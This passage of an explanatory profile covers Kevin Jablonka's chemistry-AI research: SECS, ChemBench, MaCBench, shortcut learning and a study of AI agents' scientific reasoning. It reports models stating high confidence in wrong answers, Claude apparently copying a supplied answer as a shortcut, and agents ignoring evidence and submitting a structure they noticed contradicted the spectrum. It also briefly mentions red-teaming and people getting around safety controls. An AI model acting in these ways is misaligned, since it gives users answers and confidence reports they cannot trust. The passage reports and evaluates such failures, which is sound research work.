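The GPT-3 project also gave Jablonka a practical reason to want open models. The team could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service and could not examine how the fine-tuned model represented molecules, so they began repeating the experiments with GPT-J, an open model. At the hackathon, the Berkeley and Madison team showed that GPT-2, an older open model, could do the energy task on consumer hardware, although its errors were roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as GPT-3's.

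In 2024 Jablonka took part in a session titled "Foundation Models - Open for science and open to the world" at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. According to re:publica's *Kevin Jablonka* page, he and four other speakers presented the Helmholtz Association's pilot projects, including SOL-AI, and discussed with the audience what foundation models can and cannot do.

### Identifying molecules from their spectra

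The group also builds tools that are not language models, such as SECS (Structure Elucidation from Chemical Spectra), which identifies the molecule a chemist has made. Mirza and Jablonka published it in *Nature Communications* in 2026 with Luc Patiny, Jablonka's co-author on the lab-notebook work.

Chemists often identify a molecule by proton nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). They put the sample in a strong magnetic field and record signals from its hydrogen atoms. Each signal depends on the atoms around the hydrogen, so it gives a clue about the molecule's structure, but solvents and impurities also produce signals.

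SECS first converts both spectra and molecules into lists of numbers, which act as positions in a shared space. It learns this conversion through contrastive learning, in which training on spectra paired with their molecules adjusts the numbers so that each spectrum lies close to its own molecule and far from the others. The trained model can then measure how well any molecule fits a new spectrum.

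The main obstacle was the training data. According to *Teaching a machine to read raw spectroscopic data*, a first-hand account of the project, no suitable collection of real spectra was openly available, so the team began with simulated ones. A model trained on these could not interpret real spectra at all, and adding random noise did not help enough. The team then made the simulations more realistic by broadening the peaks, distorting the baseline and adding impurities. The largest improvement came from fine-tuning on real spectra the team had measured itself.

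To identify an unknown molecule, SECS starts by searching PubChem, a large public database, for the molecules that best match its spectrum. An evolutionary algorithm then makes small changes to these candidates, such as adding an atom or removing a bond, and keeps the versions that match better. It repeats this many times and produces a ranked list with a similarity score for each structure. The evolutionary step matters most for new compounds, which are not in any database. An earlier version converted every possible arrangement of a molecule's atoms into numbers, but this took too much computing power.

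Jablonka told Körner that SECS ranked the correct structure first in more than 80 per cent of cases in one benchmark that combined several spectroscopic methods. The public web version mainly handles simple proton NMR spectra, so it may not be as accurate.

The team also compared SECS with three doctoral students and three NMR experts on 20 molecules. SECS performed about as well as the chemists and beat one of the experts. Jablonka calls the problems "challenging", but the first-hand account describes the molecules as "randomly chosen" from the team's own test set, so they may not have been especially hard. With 20 problems, a single answer changes the score by five percentage points, so the test is too small to establish whether SECS or a good specialist is better.

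Mirza suggests using SECS for a second opinion. If the structure a chemist expects ranks near the top with a high score, that supports their reading of the spectrum. If the top-ranked structures are very different from it, the chemist has a reason to look at the spectrum again.

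## Testing whether AI systems know chemistry and reason scientifically

Before testing SECS against chemists, Jablonka's group compared chemists with language models on a much larger scale using ChemBench, a benchmark of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. The preprint, *Are large language models superhuman chemists?*, appeared in 2024, and Mirza, Alampara, Kunchapu and colleagues published the final paper in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025.

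### ChemBench

Jablonka needed a way to evaluate the models he hoped to train in ChemNLP, but no existing benchmark suited him. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, he recalls that he began collecting questions after talking to Schwaller, and that his new group in Jena then added and reviewed more every day. The project took months rather than the weeks he had expected.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *FrontierMat* that the questions came from experts, exams and databases. The questions range from organic to analytical chemistry, and some require reasoning or a chemist's intuition as well as facts. Not all are multiple choice, so the group had to write software that finds the answer in a model's reply. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* that the prompt specifies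 the answer format, and a program searches the reply for a matching letter or number. If the program fails, a second language model extracts the answer.

Jablonka writes that without a human baseline, nobody could tell whether a score of 20, 50 or 80 per cent was impressive. The group therefore gave questions to 19 chemists on a website that drew the molecules because few chemists read SMILES easily. Körner writes in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* that the chemists could use aids such as Google or chemistry software for part of the test. The models could use only what they had learned in training. The group also tested two agents with access to tools, but these did worse than the best models.

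The best models outscored the chemists, in every topic according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. Jablonka is a little more cautious, saying that the leading models did better on "significant portions" of the benchmark and that many outperformed the doctoral students who took part. Körner calls all 19 participants "experienced experts", which overstates their experience if some were still students. Chemists also specialise, so a test that covers the whole subject favours a model trained on a wide range of text. The result shows that models answered more exam-type questions correctly than these 19 people, a narrower finding than the preprint's title suggests.

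Jablonka says he would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as others in exams, so he thinks chemists should perhaps be as eager to use these models. He also thinks that if models do so well in the exams that universities set, teachers need to reconsider what the exams are for.

The models did badly on some questions about chemical structures, such as predicting NMR spectra, where they gave clear answers but sometimes made basic mistakes. Their stated confidence was also unreliable, so users couldn't use it to decide which answers to check. A model that reports being 90 per cent sure should be right about nine times out of ten, but the best models often reported high confidence in wrong answers. The chemists hesitated more and sometimes admitted that they did not know.

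These scores are now out of date. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested models on 816 organic chemistry questions that required short written answers. Older models got 3 to 7 per cent right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, got 50 to 57 per cent.

By late 2026, exam questions could no longer separate some models. On MaScQA, a set of materials questions from an entrance exam, two versions of a small open model scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent. Their scores differed by almost 19 points on FrontierMat, whose 330 problems describe real materials studies and mostly ask what the researchers found. GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7 per cent on FrontierMat and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3, and there were 129 problems that no general-purpose model solved. When models gave wrong answers to questions with several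 correct options, they usually chose a plausible outcome that the study had not reported. A good materials scientist might also miss many of these questions, since the researchers had to do the experiment to find out.

### Images and laboratory data

ChemBench originally tested AI systems only on text. To test them on images, Jablonka's group worked with N. M. Anoop Krishnan's group at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi on MaCBench, which covers extracting data from papers, carrying out experiments and interpreting results. The groups made many of the questions by photographing laboratory set-ups and plotting real measurements.

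The four models they tested in 2024 were good at recognising things and poor at reasoning about them:

| Easier task | Average accuracy | Related harder task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name laboratory equipment | 0.77 | Reason about laboratory scenes, including hazards | 0.46 |
| Match a drawn molecule to its SMILES | 0.80 | Name how two isomers are related | 0.24 |
| Find the highest peak in an X-ray pattern | 0.74 | Rank the peaks by height | 0.28 |

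Random guessing would have scored about 0.14 on the isomer questions. The models also did better when Alampara and colleagues gave them the same information as text instead of an image. The crystal structures they got right tended to have more Google results, even when the task was only to count the elements in a picture. Alampara and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data. That is plausible, though well-known crystals may also be simpler.

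### Dual use and misplaced trust

Some chemical knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help people work safely or do harm. In Körner's report on ChemBench, Jablonka talks about misplaced trust rather than misuse, warning that a model that is wrong "with high conviction can lead to problems in sensitive areas of research".

The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* makes the argument at greater length. Jablonka led the project and edited every section, but a co-author wrote most of the safety section. The review distinguishes malicious users from uninformed ones, such as a chemistry undergraduate who doesn't know that an answer is dangerous and cannot tell when the model has invented a safety procedure.

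The review argues that models may not create new risks from malicious users but can amplify existing ones. Such users still face barriers: they need equipment, controlled materials and tacit knowledge, the kind chemists learn at the bench and rarely write down. The review warns against relying on these barriers, because even a small reduction in the skill required could help someone who means harm, and tests have shown that people can get around some of the controls.

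The review also finds weaknesses in the usual safeguards. Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour after training a model, and removing dangerous knowledge is difficult because the same fact can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. The review therefore proposes strict rules for a narrow class of models, such as those trained on sensitive data that is not widely available, and recommends that companies publish the results of their safety tests. Jablonka discloses in the review that OpenAI has paid him as a member of its red-teaming network, whose members probe models for dangerous behaviour.

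Critics can reply that recalling facts is different from being able to act on them. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a chemist's online essay on safety testing, questions whether asking a model about a list of hazardous substances reveals much about dangerous capability. A better test would measure whether the model can help someone plan, troubleshoot and scale up work. On that view, a high ChemBench score is weak evidence that a model could help a malicious user. A low score would not be reassuring either, because text questions, as the essay also points out, miss skills such as reading an experimental result.

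The reply does not affect the worry about uninformed users, because a student who believes a wrong safety answer can come to harm even if the model has no practical ability.

### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

A high score can also mislead when a model uses a shortcut. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026), a paper he wrote alone, takes its name from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people asking the questions. Research groups specialise in certain materials, and results in a field change over the years. A model might therefore identify which group made a material, or roughly when it was made, and predict its properties from that.

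He tested this with three models. The first predicts a property from chemical descriptors in the usual way. The second predicts the authors, journal and publication year from the same descriptors. The third predicts the property from the second model's output alone. If the third does as well as the first, the first model's score cannot show that it learned chemistry.

| Task | Result using only the guesses |
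|---|---|
| Is a MOF among the 10% most stable to heat? | Accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 for the usual model |
| Does a MOF survive removal of its solvent? | Accuracy 0.655, above the baseline but below the usual model |
| Is a perovskite solar cell among the 10% most efficient? | Accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 for the usual model |
| At what wavelength does a molecule for OLED displays emit most light? | Error between those of the usual model and of always predicting the average |
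| What is the capacity of a battery material? | No better than always predicting the average |

The battery result is useful because it shows that the method does not find shortcuts everywhere.

The two scores around 0.90 look like the best evidence for shortcuts, but they are not. Suppose there are 1,000 materials, of which 100 are in the top 10 per cent. A model that always answers "no" is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 0.90. Jablonka's baseline instead answers "yes" at random for 10 per cent of the materials, which gives

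0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Both scores are no better than always answering "no", although they look impressive next to 0.82. The same is true of the usual solar-cell model's 0.899, so these accuracies are not evidence that either solar-cell model can pick out a good cell.

They also don't show that the models fail. A model that picks 60 materials and gets 30 of them right also has an accuracy of 0.90, and a chemist might find its list very useful. Telling the difference requires other measures, such as precision, the share of the chosen materials that are in the top group.

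Jablonka gives several such measures in the appendix and warns that the result depends on the measure. For the heat stability of MOFs, the effect shrinks or disappears under some of them. The result for solvent removal is less striking but is better evidence, because the model that uses only the guesses beats the simple baselines on every measure and comes close to the usual model on precision.

The finding that descriptors reveal where a material came from does not depend on this arithmetic. For the OLED molecules, the model identified authors with 55 per cent accuracy among the 1,000 most prolific. However, a guess about the author also carries chemical information. If one group always works with the same metal, guessing the group is partly guessing the metal. The experiment shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the usual models use it.

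As in his doctoral work, Jablonka recommends splitting the data by date. He also suggests keeping all of a research group's materials in either the training or the test set.

Newer language models have a related weakness. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, which cites Jablonka's paper, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a molecule's structure to predict its properties. They described each target molecule as a change to another molecule, whose known property they gave the model. The four models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could usually work out the target's structure. But on two yes-or-no tasks about biological activity, Claude apparently copied the answer it was given, since it was right every time the two molecules had the same answer and wrong every time they differed.

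### How AI agents reason

Jablonka suggested in *Clever Materials* that agents could act as "devil's advocates" and test rival explanations for a model's success. Two months later, in April 2026, he and his colleagues published evidence that agents were bad at this. The paper, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), was another collaboration with Krishnan's group. The two groups ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They ran each model in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results.

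Some domains, such as molecular simulation, mainly require the agent to follow a known procedure, while others require it to form hypotheses and test them. In one task, the agent must identify unknown ions in a simulated solution. It can add reagents, heat the sample or do a flame test, but the sample is limited, so it must choose its experiments carefully. In another, it must work out a molecule's structure from spectra, the kind of problem that Open Philanthropy's grant was for. Agents came close to full marks on guided simulations, but no combination of model and scaffold reached 60 per cent on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

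To see how the agents had reached their answers, the team then labelled steps in each written record, or trace, as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, a change of belief or a final commitment, and linked the steps that referred to each other. In 68 per cent of traces, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 26 per cent of traces showed the agent revising a belief because a test had refuted it. One agent noticed that its proposed structure should have given a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three, but submitted the structure anyway.

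To find out what determined success, the team also gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires. They estimated ability from the answers with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. A second statistical model used these abilities to predict success on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. The abstract credits the 41.4 per cent to "the base model", but the figure covers only one measured trait of that model, its reasoning ability, which was estimated from 20 to 25 questions per domain.

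The small figure for the scaffold also needs careful interpretation. Both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls, so they were unlikely to produce very different results. The team also tried a stronger intervention, giving agents part of a successful earlier run to continue from. One or two steps were enough to help with procedural tasks, but on tasks involving spectra, ions or synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

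Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the language models under test, also labelled the traces. On a sample of 25 traces, it agreed with human experts 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and an expert had already adjusted the instructions until the labels matched their own reading. The labels also cover only what an agent wrote down, and the agent may have used evidence without mentioning it.

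Agents did best in the procedural domains, even though ignoring evidence was most common there, at 82 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that whether a result is justified depends on how the agent reached it. But a chemist can also justify a proposed structure afterwards by making the molecule and measuring it, so the agents' poor reasoning matters most when this check is expensive or nobody does it.

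The three models were also well behind the best available by late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. Newer tests still show some of the same problems. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, with 75 specialised tools available. The best model scored 0.545 out of 1, and agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though their tools had run correctly. For example, a calculation can finish normally but return a believable energy for the wrong electronic state. The test did not include the leading closed models, so the best agents would probably do better.

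Another new result challenges the April paper's claim that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" these failures. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built a scaffold that records every hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the agent's confidence in it. The agent must review the whole record before submitting an answer. With three models, this improved results on tasks such as discovering the laws of an invented physical world, and it reduced both unsupported claims and failures to revise a belief. The tasks differed from those in the April paper and some errors remained, but a scaffold designed for the problem clearly helped. The April result is therefore good evidence about simple loops but much weaker evidence about scaffolds in general.
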